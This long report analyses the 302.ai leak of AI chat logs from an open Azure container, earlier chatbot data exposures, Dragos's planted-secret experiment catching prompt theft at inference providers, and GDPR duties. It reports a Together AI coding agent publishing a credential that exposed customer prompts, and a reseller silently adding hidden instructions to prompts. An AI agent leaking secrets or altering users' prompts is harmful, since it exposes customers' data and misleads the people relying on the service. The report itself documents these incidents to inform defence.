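A company can say that it found no evidence of malicious access whether it checked a complete record of every download or had no records to check. The statement is only as reliable as the search behind it, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much the search matters.

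If criminals copied the data in 300 of 1,000 exposures like this one, an investigation that detects 95 per cent of thefts would miss 15. It would find nothing in 715 cases (those 15 and the 700 without a theft), and only about 2 per cent of the 715 would be thefts. An investigation that detects 10 per cent would miss 270 and find nothing in 970 cases, of which 28 per cent would be thefts. Someone who initially thought a theft was 30 per cent likely should be nearly reassured if the first investigation finds nothing, but should hardly change their mind after the same result from the second.

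Cybernews was probably much closer to the second position. Azure can record the time and IP address of each request for a file, but those records belong to the owner of the storage account, so a researcher who can open every file in a container still can't see who else has opened them. Outsiders can watch criminal forums for the data, but they won't find it there if a thief uses the files quietly or just keeps them.

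302.ai may not know either, since Azure's access logging is optional and the company has not said whether it had turned it on. Krebs on Security (2024) described a similar gap among customers of Amazon's cloud. The security company Permiso investigated several organisations whose accounts intruders had used to run AI models. None of the organisations had turned on full logging of the models' use, so they couldn't see what the intruders had asked. Permiso then turned on logging and put one of its own keys on the code-sharing site GitHub as bait, and someone was using it within minutes. Strangers may take much longer to find an open container than a key on GitHub, but in either case an owner who hasn't turned on logging can't see what they did.

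Without a log, 302.ai could still check its bills, since cloud companies generally charge for data that leaves their storage. Copying all 22.72 terabytes might raise a bill noticeably, but the chat logs probably come to only a few gigabytes, too little to notice among the videos that customers download every day. A normal bill would therefore be some evidence against a theft of the whole container, but practically none against a theft of the conversations.

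An owner who kept records can find out a lot about an intrusion. Radware, an Israeli security company, had an internal management interface that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in, and an intruder got into it on 19 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Radware’s Unlocked Admin API Leaked Customers’ Cloud Storage Keys* (2026) relays the company's analysis, which includes a timeline that no outside researcher could have reconstructed. According to that analysis, Radware noticed about ten hours after the first access, blocked the intruder's address and told customers what kinds of data were affected, including some customers' keys to their own cloud storage.

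Owners also have a reason to play down an incident, so their claims need checking too. One way is to see whether the owner's records show the researchers' own visit. Bondu, a maker of AI-enabled stuffed animals, left more than 50,000 chats with children readable by anyone with a Gmail account. It later said it had found no evidence of misuse beyond the researchers, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. If Bondu's records showed the researchers' access, they could detect at least one kind of unauthorised visit. The same test would work for 302.ai, because Cybernews opened files in its container. A log that doesn't show this can't be used to rule out access by anyone else.

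### How long the container was open and who could have found it

A stranger who fetched a hundred files a second could copy all 144,000 chat logs in 24 minutes, so even a short exposure gives someone who already knows where the container is enough time to steal them. A longer exposure matters mainly because it gives more people time to find the container.

Many people looking for exposed data would not have to search for it themselves. El Yadmani and colleagues drew their sample from an existing index of open containers, and other search engines list devices and servers that accept connections from anyone. Malwarebytes (2025) reported that such engines had listed Vyro AI's open server since mid-February 2025, about two months before Cybernews found it. They had also listed the server of two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, from which more than 43 million messages leaked, according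 to Fox News. Finding the data therefore took no particular skill or luck, though a listing doesn't prove that a criminal used it.

An Azure container is somewhat harder to find than a server of this sort. A scan of internet addresses leads only to Microsoft's machines, so a stranger also needs the names of the storage account and the container. Tools can guess common names or collect them from links on public web pages. If 302.ai sent customers plain links to their pictures, every link contained both names, and any recipient could have tried to request the full list of files.

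Here is how far the answers go for 302.ai:

| Question | Answer so far | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Could strangers read the files? | Yes | Cybernews, which did |
| Did anyone without permission open them? | Yes, Cybernews's researchers | Cybernews |
| Was 302.ai logging access? | Unknown | 302.ai |
| How long was the container open? | Unknown | 302.ai, if it recorded changes to its settings |
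| Had a search engine or scanner listed it? | Unknown | Whoever runs those indexes, and perhaps Cybernews |
| Did anyone steal the data? | No evidence of it, but not ruled out | 302.ai, if it kept logs, or anyone who finds a copy |

The index operators' answer would be especially useful because it doesn't depend on 302.ai's cooperation. An old, dated listing would prove that the container was already open on that date, but the lack of one would prove little because no index covers everything.

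### Five earlier cases

Other AI services have had similar accidents, and in one case the data appeared on a criminal forum.

| Case | What was open | How long | Who found it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WotNot, 2024 | Google Cloud container with 346,381 files | At least 77 days | Cybernews | Exposure, access by researchers |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Database with over a million log entries | Unknown | Wiz | Exposure, access by researchers |
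| OmniGPT, February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | The hacker advertised the data | Very probably theft |
| Vyro AI, 2025 | Server with 116 gigabytes of live logs | At least two months, probably over five | Cybernews | Exposure, access by researchers |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | Database with 300 million messages | Unknown | Harry, an independent researcher | Exposure, access, and copying of a sample by the researcher |

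The 77 days for WotNot are a minimum, because the container was already public when Cybernews found it. Electronics Media's *WotNot exposes 346K sensitive customer files* gives the dates. Cybernews found the files, which included passports and medical records, on 27 August and wrote to the company on 9 September. After a dozen more emails, WotNot closed the container on 12 November. Cluley reported that WotNot told Cybernews the container was for users of its free plan and that business customers had private storage, but neither fact shows who had read the files.

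Cybernews wrote that it was "unclear" whether anyone else had accessed the data, and it recommended checking the access logs. 302.ai used the phrase "no evidence". The two phrases may well describe the same state of knowledge, but "unclear" is better for an outsider who can't see the logs.

DeepSeek develops its own models, so its case shows that people who avoid intermediaries can have their chats exposed too. Within minutes of starting to look, Wiz found the company's database at two DeepSeek addresses that required no password. The logs held chat histories and secret keys in plain text. Strangers could also run commands on the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. In principle, an outsider could have altered records as well as read them, which public read access to a container doesn't allow.

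Wiz said that it listed what was in the database and ran no more intrusive queries, and that DeepSeek promptly secured it. The earliest log entries dated from 6 January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz published its findings on a Wednesday, which makes the date 29 January. The database was not necessarily open for the roughly three weeks between those dates. DeepSeek might have opened it to the internet after 6 January, or opened it earlier and then deleted older logs.

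Vyro AI's 116 gigabytes may also understate how much was exposed. The server never held more than a week of logs, but new entries kept replacing old ones, so someone who came back every week could have collected months of prompts. According to Daily Security Review, Cybernews found the server on 22 April 2025, reported it on 22 July and contacted a computer emergency response team six days later. That contact suggests that the server was still open. If so, it had been open for more than five months since the first listing, and at a steady rate more than 2.5 terabytes of logs would have passed through it.

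Three of those months passed between the discovery and the first report to the company. In WotNot's case, the gap was 13 days. Researchers may have good reasons for such delays, since they need to work out who owns the data and what is in it, but the files stay exposed in the meantime.

Codeway, the developer of Chat & Ask AI, reacted much faster than WotNot. Harry alerted it on 20 January 2026, and it fixed the error in all its apps within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Hackread adds that the database may have been vulnerable for a long time before that, and that it is difficult to tell whether anyone else copied it. The fix would not affect any copies already made.

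Codeway had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. Malwarebytes reported that Harry wrote a tool to look for the same mistake elsewhere and found it in 103 of 200 iOS apps. The mistake is well documented, and anyone who knew about it could have written such a tool, so it is harder to assume that nobody else had noticed Codeway's error.

Harry's own work is also hard to classify as either access or theft. According to 404 Media, he extracted a million of the exposed messages, from 60,000 users, to analyse. This literally fits "copied in order to use", but calling it theft would be misleading because he used the sample to study the leak and told the company about it. Still, he put a million private messages on another computer without their writers' consent. Wiz's approach of listing the contents and going little further is enough to prove exposure and intrudes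 less on users' privacy, though it gives a less exact picture of what leaked.

### OmniGPT, where the data was for sale

OmniGPT, an AI aggregator like 302.ai, is the closest comparison for what could follow from a leak at such a company. By 27 January 2025, someone using the name Gloomer was offering OmniGPT's data for $100 on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data. The research group KrakenLabs, quoted by SecureWorld, described the offer as containing 34 million chat messages, 30,000 email addresses (a fifth of them with phone numbers) and more than 6,000 links to files. Gloomer posted the data on the forum in February.

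Several details support the seller's claim that the data came from OmniGPT, though sellers on criminal forums can lie about their sources. The links led to documents on OmniGPT's servers, which SiliconANGLE's *AI aggregator OmniGPT reportedly breached, leaking sensitive user data online* (2025) took as a sign that the data came from there. A sample of the data also contained technical requests addressed to OmniGPT's app. Cyble's *OmniGPT Leak Claims Show Risk of Using Sensitive Data on AI Chatbots* (2025) describes a file of users' messages that included database passwords, card numbers and keys for OpenAI's API. Inventing all this would have taken a lot of work for data priced at $100.

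Some doubt remains because Cyble did not test whether the passwords worked and OmniGPT had not commented by late February. It is also unclear whether OmniGPT left something open or Gloomer broke into a properly closed system. Theft is the best-supported claim about OmniGPT, and nobody has shown that it exposed anything by mistake. In the 302.ai case, the evidence best supports accidental exposure, and nobody has shown that data was stolen.

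Some posts from 2026 attribute a leak of 300 million messages to OmniGPT. Rankiteo's *OmniGPT’s Catastrophic Leak* is one of them, but it describes the same hacker, forum and 30,000 email addresses as the 2025 reports. It dates Gloomer's post to 9 February, and its data sheet assigns the incident to 2024 in one field and 2026 in another. The 300 million figure very likely comes from the Chat & Ask AI leak, which Malwarebytes covered on 9 February 2026, exactly a year after Gloomer's post. The two leaks are easy to confuse because both apps resell access to the same models and both leaks are linked to 9 February.

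The figure from 2025 is 34 million, though its unit is less certain. SiliconANGLE describes it as lines of conversation, KrakenLabs as messages, and CyberInsider as "user-chatbot interactions". A long answer can fill many lines of a text file, so if the figure refers to lines, the number of messages could be much smaller.

### The Claude chats in Google's results

In July 2026, 404 Media found conversations with Claude in Google's search results. The chats were exposed through public links that users had created, not through an open database, as 404 Media's *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* explains. The users probably didn't realise that strangers could then find the chats through a search. In a similar case a year earlier, search engines had indexed more than 370,000 users' chats with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, including medical and psychological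 questions, according to Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*.

Whether these chats count as exposed depends on who had a right to read them. A user who sends a colleague a link means the colleague to read the chat, and perhaps anyone the colleague forwards it to, but the software lets anyone with the link read it. This doesn't matter while only a few people have the link. Once a search engine lists it, strangers can find the chat, much as they can find files with random names when Azure's Container access level lets anyone list them.

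It seems fair to call the chats exposed, because most users evidently didn't mean to publish them. "Accessed" fits badly, since a person who clicks on a search result has no reason to think the page is off limits. The chats could still be stolen, for instance if someone collected them to blackmail the users.

These users chose to share one conversation by pressing a button, a choice 302.ai's users didn't have. A shopper who wrote to the sex doll manufacturer's chatbot shared nothing with the public and had no way of knowing that the conversation was in an open container.

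### Is "breach" the right word?

Several people have used "breach" for all of this. Fadilpašić's headline about 302.ai uses it, Malwarebytes called the Chat & Ask AI case "a major data breach", and WotNot used the word for its own mistake. *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), from the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, goes furthest. It classes the DeepSeek case as an incident rather than a hazard because it considers the exposure itself a harm to users. The monitor's explanations are AI-generated and not the OECD's official view, but this one is reasonable, because a company that promises to keep conversations private has broken that promise once strangers can read them, whatever the strangers do next.

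The law may also support using "breach" broadly, since the exposure of personal data can be a reportable breach in the EU even if nobody exploited it, as Tech Jacks Solutions points out. If only proven theft counted, a company would benefit from keeping no logs, because it could truthfully say it had no evidence of theft, while a more careful competitor that kept logs might have to admit that someone had copied everything.

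These are good reasons to hold 302.ai responsible for an exposure without waiting for proof of theft, and "breach" is a fair name for the failure. But the word is much less useful to someone who wants to know what happened to their messages. An OmniGPT user who had pasted a card number into a chat had good reason to think that criminals already had it. A 302.ai user who did the same knows that researchers could read the number and that others might have read it. If both users hear only that there was a "breach", the OmniGPT user may do too little, or the 302.ai user may believe in a theft that never happened.

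It is reasonable to ask the owner of an exposed container what it checked. If the owner has no logs, its finding no evidence of access shouldn't count in its favor. Missing logs are still not a reason to write "stolen" without knowing that data was taken. 302.ai could start by saying whether logging was on while the container was open.

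## What companies between user and model do with prompts

302.ai could expose conversations only because the container held logs of them. Either 302.ai or one of its customers wanted the logs, or nobody had turned the logging off.

### Why an intermediary keeps conversations

An intermediary has several ordinary reasons to store something about a request. Only some of them require the text, and usually not for long.

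| Purpose | Does it need the full text? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | No, the model, the time and the number of tokens are enough | Until customers can no longer dispute the bill |
| Retrying a failed request | Yes | Seconds or minutes |
| Chat history | Yes, though the user's own device can hold it | As long as the user wants it |
| Debugging | Often, but only for requests that went wrong | Until someone fixes the fault |
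| Abuse checks | Yes, while the software checks it | Longer only for suspicious requests |
| Delivering pictures and videos | No, only the finished file | Until the customer has downloaded it |
| Testing the service | Yes, but a sample will do | Until the tests end |

Some customers also want logs for themselves. Tempr, which sells software for managing traffic between a company and its AI models, advertises request logs, budgets and guardrails. Budgets require only a running total of costs, and guardrails can check each message as it passes without storing it. But a manager who wants to review what the support chatbot told people last week needs the full text. A company that buys request logging for this sensible reason ends up with an archive much like the one Cybernews found.

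302.ai's logs held prompts and answers as well as billing details. They look most like a general request log, which a programmer might set up for debugging and then leave running. The ZIP archives contained summaries and attached files, so they look more like a chat history or an export feature.

The 144,000 logs also look more like a sample, a short period or the records of a single feature than a full archive of traffic from an aggregator with many customers. One busy support chatbot with a thousand conversations a day could produce that many logs in under five months. If the container held only part of 302.ai's traffic, many of its users had no conversation there. But 302.ai's total traffic is unknown, so this is only a guess.

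### What zero data retention promises

Some companies offer zero data retention, a setting or contract term under which they promise not to store prompts and answers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the anoni.net community, defines it slightly more loosely, as not routinely storing them after processing the request. This allows exceptions, such as storing a request that an abuse filter has flagged. The text also has to be in the server's memory while the model processes it, so the promise limits how long the text exists but not who can read it during that time.

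The promise is still valuable. If 302.ai had made it for all its services and kept it, the open container would have held pictures and videos but no chat logs.

Several companies may handle one request. OpenRouter, the aggregator that the Hong Kong university uses, offers more than 600 models from over 80 inference providers, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). An inference provider charges to run models on its own servers and may not have built them. A customer who turns on OpenRouter's zero-retention setting asks that neither OpenRouter nor the provider keep or reuse the data. OpenRouter then sends the request only to endpoints that it lists as eligible (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model). The setting filters destinations but cannot delete anything from a provider's server.

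It is easy to mistake the weaker setting, which only turns off training, for this one. The weaker setting excludes providers that train models on prompts, but prompts can still go to a provider that stores them for other purposes.

Suppose the furniture shop turns on zero retention at an aggregator and asks for a model that many providers offer.

1. The aggregator promises the shop that it won't keep the buyer's message, and it doesn't.
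2. It sends the message to a provider that has made the same promise to the aggregator. The shop has no contract with this provider and may not know its name.
3. The provider is short of servers that day and forwards some requests to the company that developed the model. Their contract covers price and speed but not retention.
4. The developer's security software saves part of the message.

The aggregator accurately described its own conduct to the shop, but the buyer's address is still in a log at a company the shop has never dealt with. Each promise binds only the company that made it. The blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) ("The price was never the model") describes zero retention as a promise from the last company in the chain to the first, which neither can check without a lot of effort.

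### How planted secrets show who read a prompt

From July to November, a team led by HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes several kinds of secrets: keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service AWS, server passwords, web links and references to private code repositories. The team put each secret in one prompt to one provider. It could see every attempt to use a secret because it controlled the systems that would receive those attempts.

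In an invented example, the team sends provider A a prompt containing a key at 14:05 on 25 October, with zero retention turned on, and records these details. At 17:00 someone tries to log in with the key. Nobody could have guessed it and the team never published it, so whoever used it got it from that prompt or from someone who had read the prompt. The team looks up the key in its records and finds the provider, the time and the privacy setting.

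One login like this identifies the route a prompt took but not necessarily the company that leaked it. If the prompt passed through a router (a service that chooses where to send each request, as aggregators do), a provider and a developer, any of the three could be responsible. Comparing routes narrows the search. If prompts for one developer's models attract the same visitor through several unrelated hosts, the developer is the likely source. If a secret leaks from a request that the provider rejected before any model ran, someone must have copied it early in the route.

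Logging in with a key from another person's prompt is much stronger evidence of theft than opening a link from it. There is almost no innocent reason to use the key, but a model with web access may open the link to answer the question, or a scanner may check it for malware. A visit to the link therefore proves only that some system read it.

The experiment can miss leaks but is unlikely to produce false positives. It cannot detect someone who copies a prompt but never uses the secret, so a provider with no hits may still be leaking prompts.

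### Intruders at three inference providers

Dragos found that intruders had stolen data from at least three inference providers, starting in mid-July. None of the providers knew until the researchers told them. Before then, each could truthfully have said, as Cybernews did about 302.ai, that it had no evidence of malicious access.

In the largest case, the intruder took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some of the keys came from requests the provider had rejected before a model ran. The intruder was therefore copying requests where they first arrived, before the provider decided whether to keep them, so zero retention could not protect them. In the other two breaches, some of the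 stolen requests had zero retention turned on.

The thieves wanted access to other systems. They tested some keys within hours and then looked for more passwords. Tens of thousands of automated requests to AWS used the planted keys. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at the same time, because a single rented server used secrets from both.

According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), Dragos considers it almost certain that the intruders also copied real customers' requests, because the providers processed them alongside the bait. That is very plausible, but the experiment can't quite prove it. All of Dragos's prompts contained secrets, so its records would look the same whether an intruder copied everything or only prompts with passwords. An intruder looking only for passwords might have ignored a message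 about a broken table. But copying everything and searching it later is simpler, so it isn't safe to assume that intruders skipped such messages.

### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Sellers on one marketplace for AI models collected other people's prompts without breaking into anything. The marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, so they listed a model cheaply and turned on request logging. Dragos names neither the sellers nor the marketplace, and it has not linked the marketplace to OpenRouter.

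The traced sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on what were really Dragos's test servers, and also tested several of the planted AWS keys. None of this required much skill, because the logging function is the same one honest companies use to find faults.

Stolen keys are another reason for low prices. KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), a German account of the research, relays the finding that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on them. A seller who uses someone else's account pays nothing for the model and can profit at almost any price, even without reading any prompts.

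Customers could end up using the marketplace without choosing it. One of the planted keys had been sent through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Reading that router's terms and avoiding cheap resellers would not have protected them. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped the forwarding.

Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that it could not identify. Many may be ordinary servers that companies don't advertise, so this doesn't mean that several hundred strangers were reading prompts. But customers can't ask a company about its retention policy if they don't know the company exists.

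One seller on those routes added about 1,000 hidden tokens (roughly 750 words) to every prompt, many times the length of the buyer's message about the table. The text's purpose is unclear, but hidden instructions can change a model's answers, and someone has to pay for the extra tokens. An intermediary that can read a prompt can also alter it without the user seeing the change.

### Links opened despite the privacy settings

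The third group of leaks involved companies that read prompts as part of their normal operations. Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. The privacy settings therefore failed to stop the practice. Requests with these settings may have taken different routes, so the higher share doesn't show that the settings attracted attention.

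This also happened when Dragos sent the prompts to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models. A host that runs a copy of a model on its own servers does not need to contact the developer, and a customer might choose an American host to keep data away from a Chinese lab. Visits to the links showed that information from the prompts had still reached the lab.

Dragos did not name the lab. On 24 November MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, published a notice that closely fits the description. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked zero retention. It says it recorded only links and IP addresses, and found no evidence that anyone had disclosed prompts or answers to third parties. It has deleted the recorded links and switched off the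 mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

A security scanner could plausibly explain automatic visits, but it explains less well what happened to another link. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. By then, Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so The Hacker News concludes that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

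That conclusion goes a little too far, because a stored list of links would also have contained the missing characters. Nobody has established that the chat took place at MiniMax, but if it did, it would be consistent with the company's statement that it saved only links. Employees had most likely heard from Dragos and were investigating. Even on the most charitable reading, some company had kept part of a prompt for more than three weeks, and its staff could look it up.

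Many private documents are open to anyone who has the right link, such as a signed link to a file in Azure. A company that saves "only links" may therefore be saving links that open a customer's contract or medical report.

The practice also occurred outside China. One large American provider was still returning to a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services visit web pages, which explains the first visit, but the later visits mean that the provider had kept the address.

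### What the companies admitted

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, announced that OpenRouter had removed three providers from its platform. The company also removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list, some because of the researchers' findings and others as a precaution, and notified all customers who might be affected. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously and is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. It is also requiring proof before it restores an endpoint to the list.

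This is a sensible response, and also an admission that the earlier list relied largely on the providers' own claims. By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers. Neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the same three that intruders broke into.

OpenRouter's statement links to notices from three providers. Their accounts, as KIberblick summarises them, describe quite different failures:

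| Provider | What went wrong | Affected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Requests to three models, mainly on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked the full security settings and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter from 21 October to 8 November |
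| Novita | A routing error sent some requests on to MiniMax's own API, where third parties may have read or stored them | Some requests for MiniMax models, with no dates given |

Together AI's case is the most similar to 302.ai's, because the prompts leaked from storage. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) says the incident involved a subset of the prompts sent to its service in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the samples, with authorisation, for routine software testing and put them in a private repository. An AI agent working on one of the company's public projects then included a credential for that repository in the published code. The downloaded samples contained five of the credentials the researchers had planted.

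Storing a sample for testing is among the more reasonable uses of customers' prompts, and the repository was not public. But as long as the copy existed, a single mistake could expose it to strangers. Together AI has since made zero retention the default for new accounts, so their prompts are not stored unless that setting is changed. It has also tightened its rules for coding agents, which makes the same mistake less likely. The first change will probably do more good, since it also protects against mistakes nobody has anticipated.

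Phala's case is awkward because the company specialises in private inference, a technique explained in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine, and only the software inside can read it. The machine's hardware signs a certificate identifying this software, which the customer can check before sending anything. An aggregator could then forward a prompt without being able to read it, which would solve much of the problem with services like 302.ai.

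The software inside a protected machine still reads the prompt, so an attacker who takes control of that software can read it too. The *Security Incident Report* (2026) from NEAR AI, another company that sells private inference, describes such a case. An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a free program for running models, and on 8 November could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations from its private chat service, but the intruder got chat histories from 18 older agents that ran outside the protected machines.

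Two more companies that resell MiniMax's models have warned their customers. StreamLake blamed a configuration error and said third parties might have accessed or kept requests sent to two MiniMax endpoints before 22 October, according to *Der Preis war nie das Modell*. Atlas Cloud told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed. Together with Novita's notice, these warnings support Dragos's finding that prompts given to one company were ending up at another.

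In the three intrusions and at Phala, outsiders took data from companies that may have fully intended to follow their privacy policies. Rašić argues that none of this was a security breach, because the system worked as designed and some providers merely broke their promises. That fairly describes the links and, in a way, the marketplace, but it is wrong about the intrusions and Phala. The difference matters in practice because an aggregator that drops dishonest providers still has to test the honest ones.

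There is little reason to doubt that the leaks happened, even though Dragos sells security products and benefits when companies worry about their suppliers. Much of the support for the findings comes from companies with a strong interest in denying them. OpenRouter acted on the findings, and Together AI and MiniMax admitted embarrassing failures.

Dragos tested widely used services, not a random sample of all providers, so the three intrusions don't show how common such leaks are across the industry. The three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be typical either. According to Miller, companies that offer private inference together handle at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, yet one of them, Phala, was apparently among the three. OpenRouter hasn't confirmed this.

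Nothing connects 302.ai to these results. It is not known whether its requests passed through a provider that leaked, and its exposure came from files it had stored, not from an intruder reading live traffic. The research matters to its users mainly because closing the container dealt with only the copies stored there. If 302.ai bought some of its models from inference providers, those providers may have kept the same conversations under terms that 302.ai's customers never saw.

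The same thing can happen to people who have never used an aggregator. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a security incident in November at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some users' chats with Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking app. Notion, rather than those users, had chosen Fireworks AI as the provider.

### Dealing directly with a model developer

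Dragos recommends that customers who can't run a model on their own computers buy access directly from the company that provides it. This is good advice because every company that handles a prompt can read all of it, and involving fewer companies leaves fewer places where it can leak. But the provider can still store the prompt and show it to people.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. Cox had seen internal documents, the reviewers' instructions and some real prompts. Contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and criticise several ChatGPT answers. The aim is to improve the answers, for example by making them less flattering to users. This work is separate from OpenAI's previously announced safety reviews, in which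 staff look at chats from users who may be planning to hurt someone.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through a filter that removes personal information, though it acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. Some prompts come with a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT, which sometimes includes where the user may live. The research on anonymous chat logs found that a location and a few details about someone's work can be enough to identify them. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

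Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models. It is less clear how many conversations its reviewers see and under what conditions.

A contractor who reads a conversation as part of a job is much less dangerous than a thief with a copy of it. OpenAI knows who its reviewers are and tells them to report any personal information they find, whereas anyone could have opened 302.ai's container. Going directly to the model provider is the better choice for someone who mainly fears blackmail or fraud, but it does much less for someone who doesn't want any stranger to read about their illness or marriage.

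Cox's report is about ChatGPT, which people use in an app or browser. It doesn't show that contractors read requests sent through OpenAI's API, which aggregators and shops use, and model developers often have separate terms for these business customers. If the furniture shop dropped 302.ai and connected its chatbot directly to Anthropic, one fewer company would have copies of the buyer's address. To find out what happens to Anthropic's copy, the shop would have to read Anthropic's API terms, because the privacy settings in a consumer app may not apply.

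## Who is responsible for the data

Suppose a man in Lyon who has never heard of 302.ai orders from the sex doll manufacturer, then gives its support chatbot his address and asks for delivery on Friday evening. At least four companies handle his message: the manufacturer, 302.ai, Microsoft (which stores 302.ai's files) and the developer of the model that answers. The developer's name should be in the chat log, but Cybernews has not published it.

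The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers his message if the manufacturer sells to people in the EU. A "prominent" manufacturer probably does, but this is not certain because the manufacturer is unnamed. Each company's duties under the GDPR depend on its role.

### Controller, processor and sub-processor

Under Article 4(7) of the GDPR, a controller is whoever, "alone or jointly with others", determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A processor, under Article 4(8), processes the data on the controller's behalf. Processing means almost anything a company can do with data, including storing it. Lawyers use the word "sub-processor", which doesn't appear in the regulation, for what Article 28 calls "another processor", which a processor hires to do part of the controller's work.

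Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on what it does, whatever its contract calls it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains in its Guidelines 07/2020 that a processor may choose technical details such as the software. The controller decides why to process the data, whose data to process, how long to keep it and who receives it. A controller need not see the data, so the manufacturer is a controller even if nobody there opens a chat log.

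Now take a woman in Ghent who types her home address into her own 302.ai account to get help with a letter to her landlord. The same companies have different roles:

| Company | The man writes to the manufacturer's chatbot | The woman uses her own 302.ai account |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Controller | Not involved |
| 302.ai | Processor, but controller of any logs it keeps for its own purposes | Controller |
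| Microsoft | Sub-processor | Processor |
| Model developer | Sub-processor, unless it also uses the text for its own purposes | Processor, with the same exception |

The woman decides what to type, but she has no legal duties as a controller because Article 2(2)(c) exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the service. 302.ai decides what happens to her letter after she sends it, so she can demand a copy or deletion directly from 302.ai. The man would send the same demand to the manufacturer, which would then have to get 302.ai to act. If the woman used the same interface to write the letter for her employer, the employer would normally be the controller and 302.ai a processor.

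Other AI companies make this distinction. The *Privacy Policy* of Z.ai, a Chinese model developer, names a controller for individual users and refers API customers to a separate data processing addendum, the usual name for the contract between a controller and a processor. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* for Europe also excludes content that the company processes for API customers. APIpie, another aggregator, offers such an addendum, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2023). Neither of 302.ai's FAQs mentions one.

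302.ai's role in the man's case depends on who wanted the logs. If the manufacturer asked for them to check the chatbot's answers, 302.ai kept them as a processor. If 302.ai kept them to find faults in its own service or to improve it, Article 28(10) makes it the controller of those copies. It would then need its own legal basis for storing a stranger's message about a sex doll, and would probably struggle to find one.

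### What the companies have to do

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to protect data in proportion to the risk. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21) that a leak alone does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. A controller would find that hard to prove for a container of private conversations that anyone could read without a password.

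Article 28 allows the manufacturer to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees". The manufacturer also needs a written contract that requires 302.ai to follow the manufacturer's instructions and keep the data secure, allows the manufacturer to carry out audits, and sets out what happens to the data when the service ends. 302.ai needs the manufacturer's written permission to bring in Microsoft or a model developer. It must bind them to the same duties, and it is fully liable to the manufacturer if they fail to meet them.

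Articles 33 and 34 cover notices after a breach. With invented dates, they would work like this for the man's message:

1. On Monday at 9:00, 302.ai reads an email from Cybernews and confirms that the container is open. As a processor, it has to tell the manufacturer "without undue delay".
2. The manufacturer gets the message on Tuesday at 10:00. Under the EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022, this is when it becomes aware of the breach, so it has 72 hours, until Friday at 10:00, to notify the data protection authority. It can send missing details later.
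3. It may skip this notice only if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
4. If the risk to customers is high, it also has to tell them without undue delay.

302.ai is the controller for the woman's letter, so its own 72 hours start on Monday. According to the same guidelines, a controller without an office in the EU has to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, instead of dealing with just one.

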